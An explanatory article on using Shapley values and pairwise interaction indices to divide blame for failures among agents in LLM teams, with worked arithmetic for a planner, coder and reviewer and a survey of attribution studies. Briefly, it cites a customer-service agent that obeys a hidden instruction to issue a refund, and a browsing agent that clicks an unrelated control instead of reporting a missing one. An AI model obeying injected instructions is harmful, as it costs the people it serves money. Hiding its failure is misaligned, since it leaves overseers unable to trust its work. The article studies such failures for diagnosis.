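# Shapley-style blame attribution for agents and pairs of agents in AI teams

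## What does it mean to replay an agent team with some agents replaced?

An agent team is a group of AI agents, usually language models with separate roles and tools, that exchange messages while working on one task. When a team fails, its developers want to know which agents to fix. One way to find out is Shapley-style blame attribution, in which they rerun the task many times, replacing a different selection of agents with substitutes each time, and count how often the team fails. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, turns those failure rates into each agent's share of the failure. Related formulas score each pair of agents.

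Some teams have two or three agents, and others have many more. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at the AI company Anthropic in which a lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Early attempts at an earlier version of the project had failed because the agents lost track of its state and stopped working together effectively. Failures like that are hard to attribute to one agent, and they are not rare. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Stoica and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven agent-team frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three main groups, one of which is misalignment between agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent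 systems* (2026) adds that agents cooperate well when they can treat each other like tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers.

### A team of three

Suppose a software team has a planner P, a coder C and a reviewer R. A user asks for a program that reads a file of bank transactions and prints a total for each month. P writes a plan that lists the requirements, and C writes the program from the plan. R reads the program and either approves it or sends it back with comments. A set of tests then checks the program, which usually fails.

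A run is one execution of the task, from the user's request to the finished program. The trace records every message, tool call and tool result in the run, in order. The outcome score measures how badly the run ended, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it is 1 if the program fails any test and 0 if it passes them all. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) scores runs on the same scale and prefers fixed rules, such as tests, to a language model judge, because the judge adds its own noise.

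Suppose the trace of a failed run shows that P's plan did not mention that the file mixes two currencies, that C's program added euros to dollars, and that R approved it. P made the earliest mistake, but a better plan might not have saved the run, because C might have ignored the extra line. A more alert C might also have noticed the two currencies without P's help, and a stricter R might have caught the error. The trace can't confirm any of this because it records only the path the team took. On any other path, the remaining agents would have received different messages and might have acted differently.

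A reader can wrongly blame the step that does the visible damage. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call costs the company money, but the agent had already decided to issue the refund before making it.

### How far reading the trace gets

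Most work on the problem has nevertheless relied on reading logs of failed runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task of failure attribution and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 agent teams. Human experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. At best, language models identified the agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%.

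Those scores have risen considerably. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model map which steps of a run used the results of which earlier steps, and reached 72.3% accuracy on the agent and 52.7% on the step. But these scores measure agreement with the experts' labels. A decisive error is defined by what would have happened after a correction, while the experts applied that definition by reading and discussing logs.

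Such labels may not be reliable. In the benchmark from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), expert annotators who read the same trace disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Often they had different ideas of what a correct run would look like. One might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept a team that started by writing code. For *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In one case they describe, the agent in charge told a web-browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made a mistake, so a label that names only one of them wrongly clears the other.

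Language models have the same difficulty when asked directly what would have happened. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models predict how a team would do without certain agents, then ran the team without them. On PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks based on Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases. Mostly, the models predicted success where the smaller team failed. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5-mini.

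The alternative is to change something and run the team again. Ma and colleagues treat any blame read from a log as an untested hypothesis. To test it, they edit the suspect message or plan, let the team continue from that point, and see whether the failure goes away. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, also gets its labels by intervention. Its builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the case only if the run then failed. But Ma and colleagues found that several repairs could each rescue the same failed run, so intervention does not always identify a single culprit. If correcting either the plan or the code would have been enough, it makes more sense to ask how much of the failure belongs to each agent than which agent caused it.

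### Replays, coalitions and v(S)

To measure this, the developers need a second version of each agent, called the reference agent, which takes the original's place and gives them something to judge the original against. For C, it could be a coder with the same instructions and tools but a stronger language model. Replacing an agent is usually more informative than removing it, since a team with no coder produces no program.

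A coalition, written S, is the set of agents that stay in their original version while reference agents replace all the others. A replay is a new run of the same task with a chosen coalition, in which the agents write new messages instead of repeating the old ones. In a replay with the coalition {R}, the reviewer has the same model, instructions and tools as before, but it reads a new program that a different coder wrote from a different plan, so its comments will differ too. Agents that act on the outside world need mock tools, as in Shah's demonstrations, or each replay of the customer-service case could pay out another refund.

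The value function v(S) is the expected failure score when exactly the agents in S are originals:

v(S) = E[Y(S, ξ)]

Y(S, ξ) is the outcome score of one replay with coalition S. The symbol ξ stands for everything random in that replay, such as the words that the models happen to generate, and E is the average over that randomness. When the score is 0 or 1, v(S) is simply a failure rate, and developers estimate it by counting. If 70 out of 100 replays with a given coalition fail, the estimate is 0.70. (Papers differ in their notation. Lu and colleagues let S stand for the agents that they replace, so their S is the complement of the coalition as defined here.)

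Each agent is either original or replaced, so a team of n agents has 2ⁿ coalitions. The software team has three agents and therefore eight coalitions. The failure rates below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Original agents (S) | Reference agents | Failure rate v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | P, C, R | 0.10 |
| P | C, R | 0.20 |
| C | P, R | 0.30 |
| R | P, C | 0.10 |
| P, C | R | 0.70 |
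| P, R | C | 0.25 |
| C, R | P | 0.40 |
| P, C, R | none | 0.90 |

In the row for P and C, the original planner and the original coder work with a reference reviewer, and the team fails in 70 replays out of 100. In the top row, reference agents fill all three roles and the team still fails at a rate of 0.10, perhaps because the task is hard or the reference agents are imperfect. The original agents are not to blame for that 0.10, because none of them is on the team.

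What remains is the quantity to divide:

v(all) − v(none) = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80

Together, the three originals add 0.80 to the failure rate, compared with the three references. When a single original joins a team of references, P adds 0.10, C adds 0.20 and R adds nothing, for a total of 0.30. The other 0.50 appears only when originals work together. For example, R is a lax reviewer that does no measurable harm in a team that gives it little to catch, but it raises the failure rate from 0.70 to 0.90 when it joins the original planner and coder. The 0.80 would be easy to divide if each agent added a fixed amount, but R's effect depends on who else is on the team, so any division needs a rule that accounts for this.

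### One failed run, or a failure rate

A developer may want to know why last night's run failed or why the team fails as often as it does, and the answers can differ. In the table, the original R makes failure more likely when P and C are also originals, but in last night's run R may have noticed the mixed currencies and asked for a correction that C never made. R's share of the failure rate would still rightly count against it, because that share measures R's average effect on the team, but it would not explain last night's failure well.

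Shah studies a single recorded run of one agent. He holds some steps fixed at what the agent actually did, lets the agent decide the other steps afresh, and estimates the probability of a bad outcome, so his coalitions consist of steps rather than agents. Lu and colleagues estimate each agent's average effect across 100 task instances per benchmark, with three independent runs of each configuration, to decide what to change in the team as a whole. The invented table falls between these two cases because it gives failure rates for repeated attempts at one task.

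Averaging over many tasks can hide opposite effects on different kinds of task. Suppose a terse planner lowers the failure rate by 0.20 on easy tasks and raises it by 0.20 on hard ones. Its average effect over an equal mix is zero, so a developer who looks only at the average will leave the planner unchanged.

### Where the idea came from

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley published his rule for dividing the extra gain that people can make by working together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, recount how others later applied it to the costs of shared resources and to damages in legal cases where several parties had caused harm one after another. Their own contribution was to use it to divide a group's blame among its members.

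By then, machine learning researchers already used the rule to measure how much each input contributes to a model's output. They also used it to divide rewards among agents that learn by trial and error. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) surveys this work before proposing its own training signals for groups of language models.

In February 2025, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended replay to language-model agents in *Who's the MVP?*, which they describe as the first use of Shapley values to measure capabilities in such agents. They split a single agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, ran every module by default. They then put the model under test into each of the 16 possible combinations of modules and measured the success rate. The default modules served as reference agents, although v(S) counted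 successes, whereas a study of blame counts failures.

In 2026, Lu and colleagues extended the procedure to whole agents. Their teams included some whose members worked independently, some whose members talked freely with each other and some whose members took orders from a coordinator. They limited each team to four to six agents so that it was practical to run every coalition.

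## How do the replays become a share of the failure for each agent?

The developers divide the 0.80 among the three original agents by imagining a team of only reference agents and putting the originals back one at a time. They attribute to each original the rise in the failure rate when it joins. That rise depends on which originals have already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order.

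Before the replays, the developers choose one reference agent for each role and keep it the same throughout. When Lu and colleagues used rewritten prompts as references, for instance, they kept each agent's new prompt the same across all coalitions. If the reference coder changed between coalitions, a difference in failure rates could come from that change rather than from the original agents. For the software team, replaying each of the eight coalitions 100 times takes 800 runs. The developers then calculate each agent's share from the table of failure rates.

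### Six orders of joining

With reference agents in all three roles, the team fails at a rate of 0.10. Putting the original planner P back raises the rate to 0.20, so P adds 0.10. Restoring the original coder C then raises it to 0.70, an increase of 0.50, and restoring the original reviewer R raises it to 0.90, an increase of 0.20. The three increases must sum to 0.80, the difference between the two teams' failure rates, because the steps lead from the reference team to the failing team.

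In another order the same agents add different amounts. If R joins first, it adds nothing. C then adds 0.30, and P, joining last, adds 0.50. Three agents can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | P adds | C adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, R | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P, R, C | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C, P, R | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C, R, P | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| R, P, C | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
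| R, C, P | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.092 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they sum to 0.80, apart from rounding. C's share is a little over half of the total. R gets a small share for the harm it does alongside P or C.

The order in which the agents join is independent of the order in which they work. In every replay, the planner writes its plan before the coder starts, whichever version of each is on the team.

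### The formula and its weights

For larger teams nobody wants to list every order, since even six agents have 720. The usual formula groups together the orders that lead to the same comparison. For agent i in a team N of n agents, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is the marginal effect of i on S, which is the change in the failure rate when the original i replaces its reference on a team that already includes the originals in S.

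The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which i joins immediately after the members of S. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders before i, the remaining n − |S| − 1 agents can arrive in (n − |S| − 1)! orders after it, and there are n! orders altogether. In a team of three, an agent joins first in two of the six orders and last in two. It joins straight after one particular colleague in only one. The weights are therefore 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two:

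φ(P) = 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.292

Lu and colleagues note that these weights give each coalition size the same total weight. A plain average over coalitions, known in game theory as the Banzhaf index, would instead weight each of P's four marginal effects by 1/4. The results would be 0.2875 for P, 0.4125 for C and 0.0875 for R. They sum to 0.7875, which leaves 0.0125 of the 0.80 unassigned.

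The developers could also start from the failing team and swap in references one at a time. The Shapley values would be the same, because reversing any order of putting the originals back gives an order of taking them out.

### Why not change one agent at a time?

A simpler method is leave-one-out, the drop in the failure rate when a reference replaces one original and all the other originals stay. It needs only four of the eight coalitions. One can also go the other way and put a single original into the reference team. Neither method divides the 0.80:

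| Method | P | C | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One original added to the references | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.092 | 0.80 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.35 |

Adding a single original under-counts because it misses every failure that needs two or more originals. Leave-one-out over-counts because it charges those failures more than once. If a run fails only when a vague plan meets a careless coder, replacing P would prevent the failure and so would replacing C, and each of them gets the full amount. (All three methods rank the agents in the same order here, which helps explain why developers use leave-one-out as a cheap substitute.)

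Shah tested this on a small simulated run in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. A third step is irrelevant. The gap to divide is 1 − q² = 0.91, so q, the chance that a step goes wrong when the agent decides it again, is 0.3. If one of the two steps is already held at its bad choice, holding the other raises the chance of failure from 0.3 to 1, an effect of 0.7. Measured this way, the effects of the two steps sum to 1.4, which is more than the gap. If the other step is left free, the effect of holding a step is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21. Each step's Shapley value is the average of 0.7 and 0.21, or 0.455. Shah's sampled estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one.

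For overdetermined failures, the errors are reversed. Suppose P's plan and C's code would each ruin every run on their own. Replacing only one of them changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, while adding either one to a perfect reference team raises the failure rate from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives them 0.5 each. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) reports both patterns in a simulated payment system where messages between computers arrive late or get lost. In one episode the loss was $28, and restoring either of two faulty messages would have prevented it. The Shapley value assigned $14 to each. In 70 other episodes, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, and restoring one message at a time gave every message a score of zero.

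*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) varied how many agents had to change before a team could succeed. Four simulated agents moved through a graph and chose its upper or lower level at each step. The team scored a point if at least m of them chose the lower level and lost a point otherwise. All four always chose the upper level. With m = 1, any one agent could have made the team succeed by changing, so leave-one-out assigned the full loss to each agent, for a total of four times the loss. With m = 2, no agent could have done so alone, so leave-one-out assigned no blame, while the Banzhaf index assigned more than the whole loss in total. The Shapley values summed to exactly the loss for every m, with a quarter assigned to each agent.

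In some teams both one-at-a-time methods give every agent zero. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a vote among three people in which any two form a majority. The equivalent here is a three-agent team that always fails when two or three of its agents are originals and always succeeds otherwise. Swapping a single agent in either the all-original or the all-reference team never changes the outcome, so both methods give zero even though the original team always fails. The Shapley value gives each agent 1/3, because the second original to join always causes the failure and each agent is second in a third of the orders.

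### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders divides the total exactly, but so would many other rules, such as equal shares for everyone. Serrano separates rules that predict how people will divide a gain from rules that recommend a division, and uses the Shapley value as the example of the second kind. The argument for the Shapley value starts from four conditions, or axioms, that a good division should meet.

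- Efficiency: the shares sum to v(all) − v(none). For the software team that means the whole 0.80, with nothing left over and nothing charged twice. Leave-one-out breaks this condition.
- Symmetry: two agents get equal shares if they have the same effect on the failure rate whichever other originals are present. Their job titles make no difference, and neither does which of them made the mistake that a reader of the trace would notice.
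- Null player: an agent whose replacement never changes the failure rate, in any coalition, gets zero. An agent that only formats the finished program might qualify. R does not, since it adds 0.20 to a team with P and C. A bad agent with an equally bad reference also gets zero, so a zero share is not a certificate of good work.
- Additivity: if the failure score is the sum of two scores, each agent's share is the sum of its shares for the two. Suppose every failed run either crashes or prints wrong totals, never both. The developers can divide the crashes and the wrong totals separately and add up the results. P's 0.292 might consist of 0.25 for wrong totals and 0.042 for crashes.

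Additivity also means that an agent's share for a mixed set of tasks is the average of its shares for the separate tasks.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four conditions. His 1953 paper lists three axioms because one of them covers both efficiency and null players. The proof starts with a simple kind of failure, which adds a fixed amount to the failure rate when every member of some group is an original and adds nothing otherwise. Agents outside the group are null players, so they get zero. Agents inside it all have the same effect, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares sum to the fixed amount. If P and C add 0.30 together and nothing separately, each must get 0.15 and R gets zero.

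Any table of failure rates is the reference team's rate plus a sum of such pieces, one for each group of agents, some of which may be negative. The first three axioms determine how to divide each piece, and by additivity, an agent's total share is the sum of its shares of the pieces. Together, the axioms determine every agent's share, so any other rule must break at least one of them. Equal shares, for example, would assign blame to null players.

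Additivity is perhaps the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair, since it seems more like a bookkeeping convenience. But Triantafyllou and colleagues restate and prove a version of the result that doesn't need it, in which the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Contribution monotonicity means that if C's marginal effect on every coalition is at least as large in one situation as in another, C's share must be at least as large there too. These results make it hard to replace the Shapley value without giving up an attractive property. However, Shapley wrote his axioms to put a value on playing a game, and the results don't settle whether the axioms also suit blame.

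### Negative shares

An original that is better than its reference may have a negative share. Suppose a strict reviewer replaces the lax one, while the planner, coder and references stay the same. The four rows of the table without R do not change. In the rows with R, the failure rate is now 0.05 for R alone, 0.15 for P and R, 0.15 for C and R, and 0.40 for all three. The total to divide falls from 0.80 to 0.30, and the shares are 0.20 for P, 0.25 for C and −0.15 for R.

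R's negative share means that, averaged over the orders of joining, the strict reviewer lowers the failure rate by 0.15 compared with the reference reviewer. Replacing it would be a mistake, even though the team fails in 40% of its runs. P and C do exactly the same work as before, but their shares are smaller because the strict reviewer catches some of their errors. An agent's share therefore depends on which other agents are in its team.

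Percentages become confusing when an agent's value is negative. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* defines an agent's credit ratio as its Shapley value divided by the total. In the new team, that makes P responsible for 67% of the added failure, C for 83% and R for −50%. Sharma avoids the word "share" for this reason and writes of "signed allocations". In Sharma's study, message faults reduced the overall losses of a simulated agent that shipped goods at the first sign of payment, because it could not act on a message that never arrived. The developers of the software team would do better to report the three signed numbers next to the 0.30 than to turn them into percentages.

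Some versions of the method never produce negative values. Triantafyllou and colleagues let the replacements play the best possible strategy given what the remaining original agents do. A replacement can always copy the original agent, so replacing an agent never hurts, and no agent's blame falls below zero. Using a language model chosen in advance as the reference does not guarantee this.

### If the run failed, is there anything to divide?

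*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* argues against using Shapley values for failed runs. It scores each run from 0 for a failure to 1 for a full success, and uses Shapley values to divide a successful run's score among the agents as credit. In a failed run, the credits would have to sum to zero, which, according to the paper, blurs responsibility and risks punishing agents that tried to repair the damage along with the agent that caused it. For failures, its method instead searches for the first harmful message.

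The natural reply is to divide the gap between the failing team and the reference team. The efficiency property makes the credits sum to the team's score minus the reference team's score, which equals the team's own score only if the reference team scores zero. In the running example, the reference team succeeds at a rate of 0.90 and the original team at 0.10, so the credits for success sum to −0.80 and are the same shares as before with the signs reversed. Even if the original team had failed every time and scored zero, there would be −0.90 to divide. Triantafyllou and colleagues had already defined total blame this way, as the difference between the best result a team could have achieved and the result it did achieve.

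This reply works only if the references can do the task. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* allows stand-ins that do nothing. A planner, a coder and a reviewer that do nothing will never produce a working program, so that reference team always fails. If the original team always fails too, the gap is zero and the objection is correct.

Credits that sum to zero can still be informative. Suppose a team of two agents, A and B, always fails, and so does its reference team. The original A with the reference B fails only half the time, while the reference A with the original B always fails. In failure terms, A's share is −0.25 and B's is 0.25. The developers learn that they should keep A and replace B, even though the shares don't add up to any of the team's failure rate.

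A gap of zero can also be correct. Sharma splits each simulated agent's loss into three parts: the effect of the message faults, the gap to the best policy that uses no hidden information, and the loss that even this policy would suffer. The most cautious agent lost $31.37 per episode on average, all of it in the third part, so there was no avoidable loss to divide. But that conclusion depends on the quality of the reference. If the software team used a reference coder that also added euros to dollars, the gap would shrink and C would seem blameless.

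The worry about repairs is harder to answer. If the original R rescues runs more often than its reference does, its share rightly goes down. If it tries to rescue runs but succeeds less often than the reference, its share goes up, even when each attempt was better than doing nothing. The share also covers everything the agent did, so it doesn't identify which message did the harm. The paper's alternative is more useful for training in this respect, because it pairs the harmful message with a better one and so gives the model a specific correction to learn from.

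That alternative has its own weaknesses, and the paper proposes it without testing it. It identifies a single message, so it cannot represent a failure that two agents caused together. It also relies on a judge to decide from the beginning of a run whether the run is still on track. To reduce calls to the judge, it uses a binary search, which checks the midpoint of the run and then continues in only one half. This finds the first error reliably if a run that goes off track stays off track. But if P makes a mistake, R repairs it and C then makes another, the midpoint may fall between the repair and C's mistake. The search would then continue in the second half and identify C's mistake as the first error.

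## What do pairwise terms show that per-agent values hide?

Teams with identical Shapley values can need different repairs. For example, three teams might each consist of agents 1, 2 and 3. In all three, the reference agents never fail, the original team fails in 80% of its runs, and replacing agent 3 makes no difference. The Shapley values are also the same, at 0.4 each for agents 1 and 2 and zero for agent 3. The teams differ only in how often they fail when agent 1 or agent 2 is the only original agent left.

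| How the team fails | Only agent 1 original | Only agent 2 original | Both original | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Conjunctive failure | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Overdetermined failure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In the team with separate faults, agent 1 ruins 40% of the runs and agent 2 ruins a different 40%. Repairing one agent halves the failure rate, and the developers have to repair both to bring it to zero. The conjunctive failure occurs only if both agents are at fault, so the developers can end it by repairing whichever agent is easier to fix. With the overdetermined failure, a single repair changes nothing, so a developer who tries one repair at a time may give up on both, even though making both would end the failures.

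The last column is an interaction index, which measures how far a pair's joint effect differs from the sum of the two agents' separate effects. In these small teams, it is the failure rate with both originals minus the rates with each original alone. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), a paper on decisions with several criteria, roughly links a positive index to a logical "and" and a negative one to a logical "or".

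Leave-one-out would also distinguish these teams, since it gives each of the two agents 0.4 in the first team, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. But it doesn't show which colleague an agent's effect depends on. In the software team, the planner P has a leave-one-out score of 0.50 and a Shapley value of 0.292. The difference means that P's effect depends on its colleagues, but a developer can't tell from those two numbers whether the coder C or the reviewer R is responsible.

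### Scoring one pair

For two agents i and j, and a coalition S that contains neither of them, the second difference is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The second difference compares how much the original agent i adds to the failure rate when j is also an original with how much it adds when j is a reference. With a reference reviewer, the original planner P adds 0.10 next to a reference coder and 0.40 next to the original coder C, so the second difference is 0.30. The formula gives the same result, 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30. With the original reviewer, the second difference is 0.90 − 0.25 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.35. Swapping the roles of P and C doesn't change the score, so it describes the pair rather than either agent.

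The Shapley interaction index averages the second differences over all the coalitions that the other agents can form:

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ second difference at S ]

The weights come from random joining orders, as they do for the Shapley value, except that i and j join together as one agent. In a team of three, the remaining agent joins before the pair in half the orders and after it in the other half, so both second differences have weight 1/2.

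| Pair | Third agent is a reference | Third agent is an original | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| P and R | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| C and R | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.125 |

All three pairs do more harm together than their members do separately, and P and C stand out. The developers need no new replays for this, because the eight failure rates that they have already measured are enough. (The estimates are noisier than those of single effects, since each second difference combines four measured rates.)

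The index also measures how much one agent's share depends on which version of another agent is on the team. P's Shapley value is 0.45 when the original coder is fixed and only P and R can change, but 0.125 when the reference coder is fixed instead. The difference, 0.325, is the index for P and C. So if the developers adopt the reference coder, the planner's share will drop from 0.292 to 0.125 even though the planner stays the same.

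According to *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed this index for pairs, and Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it to larger groups, and he and Marc Roubens developed axioms for it.

An index of zero means that the two agents' effects add up, not that the agents fail independently. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each independently ruined a random 40% of runs. They would sometimes ruin the same run, so together they would cause failures in 64% of runs instead of 80%. The index would be −0.16, although neither agent influences the other. A modest negative index may therefore reflect only chance overlap between the two agents' faults.

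### What remains of each agent's share

An agent's Shapley value includes half of the index for every pair the agent belongs to. Subtracting those halves leaves the agent's main effect. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) describe this as a natural way to define the main effect.

| | P | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.092 |
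| Half of the agent's pair terms | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.100 |
| Main effect | 0.092 | 0.192 | −0.008 |

The main effects sum to 0.275 and the three pair terms sum to 0.525, so the pair terms account for almost two thirds of the total added failure of 0.80.

R's whole share comes from its pairings with the planner (P) and the coder (C). If the developers replace both P and C, they can keep the original R, and the failure rate will be 0.10, the same as with a reference reviewer. R still adds 0.10 to the failure rate if they replace only P, and 0.05 if they replace only C.

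The large term for P and C also means that the developers can expect less from a second repair than from the same repair made alone. Replacing both agents lowers the failure rate by 0.80, which is 0.35 less than the sum of their leave-one-out scores, 1.15. This overlap of 0.35 is the second difference with the original reviewer in place. Once the reference coder is on the team, replacing the planner lowers the failure rate by only another 0.15.

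For that decision, the second difference with every other agent still original is more useful than the average. Fujimoto and colleagues treat it as a separate index, along with the second difference when no other agent takes part. For P and C these two values are 0.35 and 0.30, so the average is a good guide to both here, though it may not be in larger teams.

Averages can mislead about single agents too. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components of one agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, planning had a Shapley value of −0.057 for accuracy. But adding planning to the other four components cut accuracy from 0.42 to 0.24, a drop about three times as large as that average. The result comes from 100 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

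### When a positive score is bad news

Developers who are planning repairs may prefer to score the failure avoided. Let D be the set of agents that they replace, and let

w(D) = v(all) − v(all except D)

Replacing the coder avoids 0.65, replacing the planner avoids 0.50, and replacing both avoids 0.80. With the original reviewer in place, the second difference for that pair is 0.80 − 0.65 − 0.50 + 0 = −0.35, compared with +0.35 under v.

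When two faults make each other worse, the pair gets a positive score if we measure the harm from the faults and a negative score if we measure the benefit of repairing them, even with the same agents and replays. The repair score is negative because fixing one fault reduces the benefit of fixing the other.

Game theorists call w the dual of v, and Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens define it with the same formula in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. The Shapley values do not change, since they are the same whether the original agents join or leave one at a time. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (2026) states this property as an axiom for voting, under which a player's power should be the same whether it is measured by winning or by blocking. The interaction index of a pair, however, reverses sign. In *Bi-capacities Part I*, Grabisch and Labreuche (2007) give the general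 rule that moving to the dual multiplies the index of a group of s agents by (−1)^(s+1), so single agents and groups of three keep their sign.

Main effects also change, because they depend on the pair terms. Under w they are 0.492 for P, 0.642 for C and 0.192 for R. R's share therefore comes entirely from its pairings when developers add originals to a team of references, but when they start from the failing team, replacing R has a clear benefit of its own.

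There are four common combinations of set and score, and each gives a different pattern of signs:

| The set contains | The score is | Shapley value of P | Index for P and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | Failure rate | 0.292 | 0.325 |
| Originals | Success rate | −0.292 | −0.325 |
| Replaced agents | Failure rate | −0.292 | 0.325 |
| Replaced agents | Failure avoided | 0.292 | −0.325 |

Much of the literature scores success, so readers come to see a positive index as good. *Det-MASO* (2026) computes the exact Shapley interaction index for a group of trained agents whose combined output determines an investment portfolio's score, and a positive index means that two agents create more value together than separately. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) reports pairwise synergies alongside per-agent scores for agents that learn by trial and error, and treats positive synergy in cooperative tasks as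 a sign of collective intelligence. A reader who interprets failure rates the same way will mistake the most harmful pair for the best collaborators. A report on a failed team should therefore state what its sets contain and whether a high score is good or bad.

### A term for all three agents

The second difference for P and C rises from 0.30 to 0.35 when the original reviewer joins. The extra 0.05 appears only when all three agents are originals, so it does not belong to any pair.

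It is a piece of the kind that Shapley used in his proof, with one for each group of agents. Game theorists call these pieces Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. To find a group's dividend, one takes its failure rate and subtracts the reference team's rate and the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. In a single formula, the dividend of S is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

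where the sum runs over every coalition T inside S, including the empty one and S itself. For the software team the results are:

| Group | P | C | R | P, C | P, R | C, R | P, C, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The dividends sum to 0.80. The Shapley value splits each one equally among the members of its group, so C gets 0.20 from its own dividend, 0.15 from its pairing with P, 0.05 from its pairing with R and 0.017 from the group of three.

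The Shapley interaction index allocates the same dividends differently. As Grabisch and colleagues explain, a pair receives its own dividend in full, plus 1/(t − 1) of the dividend of every larger group of t agents that contains it. P and C therefore get 0.30 plus half of 0.05, or 0.325. But the other two pairs also get half of the 0.05, so the pair terms include 0.075 from a dividend of only 0.05. Offsetting the extra 0.025 lowers each agent's main effect by 0.008. This adjustment fully explains R's main effect of −0.008, so a developer should not take that value as evidence that the original reviewer helps.

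The distortion is tiny with three agents, but not in a team of six that fails only when all six are originals. There, the full group has a dividend of 1 and every other group has a dividend of 0. Each of the 15 pairs gets an index of 1/5, so the pair terms sum to 3, and every agent has a main effect of −1/3 even though no original ever prevents a failure.

### Three indices for the same pairs

Researchers have proposed other indices, partly because of this inflation. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that many indices satisfy the natural extensions of Shapley's four axioms to pairs. Each proposal therefore adds a condition or drops one.

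Grabisch and Roubens added the recursive axiom for the Shapley interaction index. It requires a pair's score to equal the change in one agent's value when the other is always present instead of always absent, the comparison that gave 0.45 − 0.125 for P and C. Tsai and colleagues consider this axiom less natural than Shapley's own. They also object that the resulting index is not efficient, because the Shapley values already sum to the total without the pair scores.

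Fujimoto and colleagues also found the recursive axiom too technical, but they kept the index and found a better argument for it. Agents that have an effect only when all of them are present behave like a single agent, so their interaction should equal the share that this merged agent would get. Agents 1 and 2 are such a pair in the conjunctive failure, where the merged agent's share and the index are both 0.8. The Shapley interaction index is the only index that satisfies this requirement along with other standard axioms, which weakens the objection to the recursive axiom. The objection about efficiency still holds, although using main effects in place of Shapley values restores the correct total.

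Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index prioritizes efficiency. It gives each agent only what that agent adds to a team of references and divides everything else among the pairs. A pair still gets its own dividend in full, but a larger group's dividend is now divided equally among the pairs inside it, so the software team's 0.05 becomes 0.017 for each pair.

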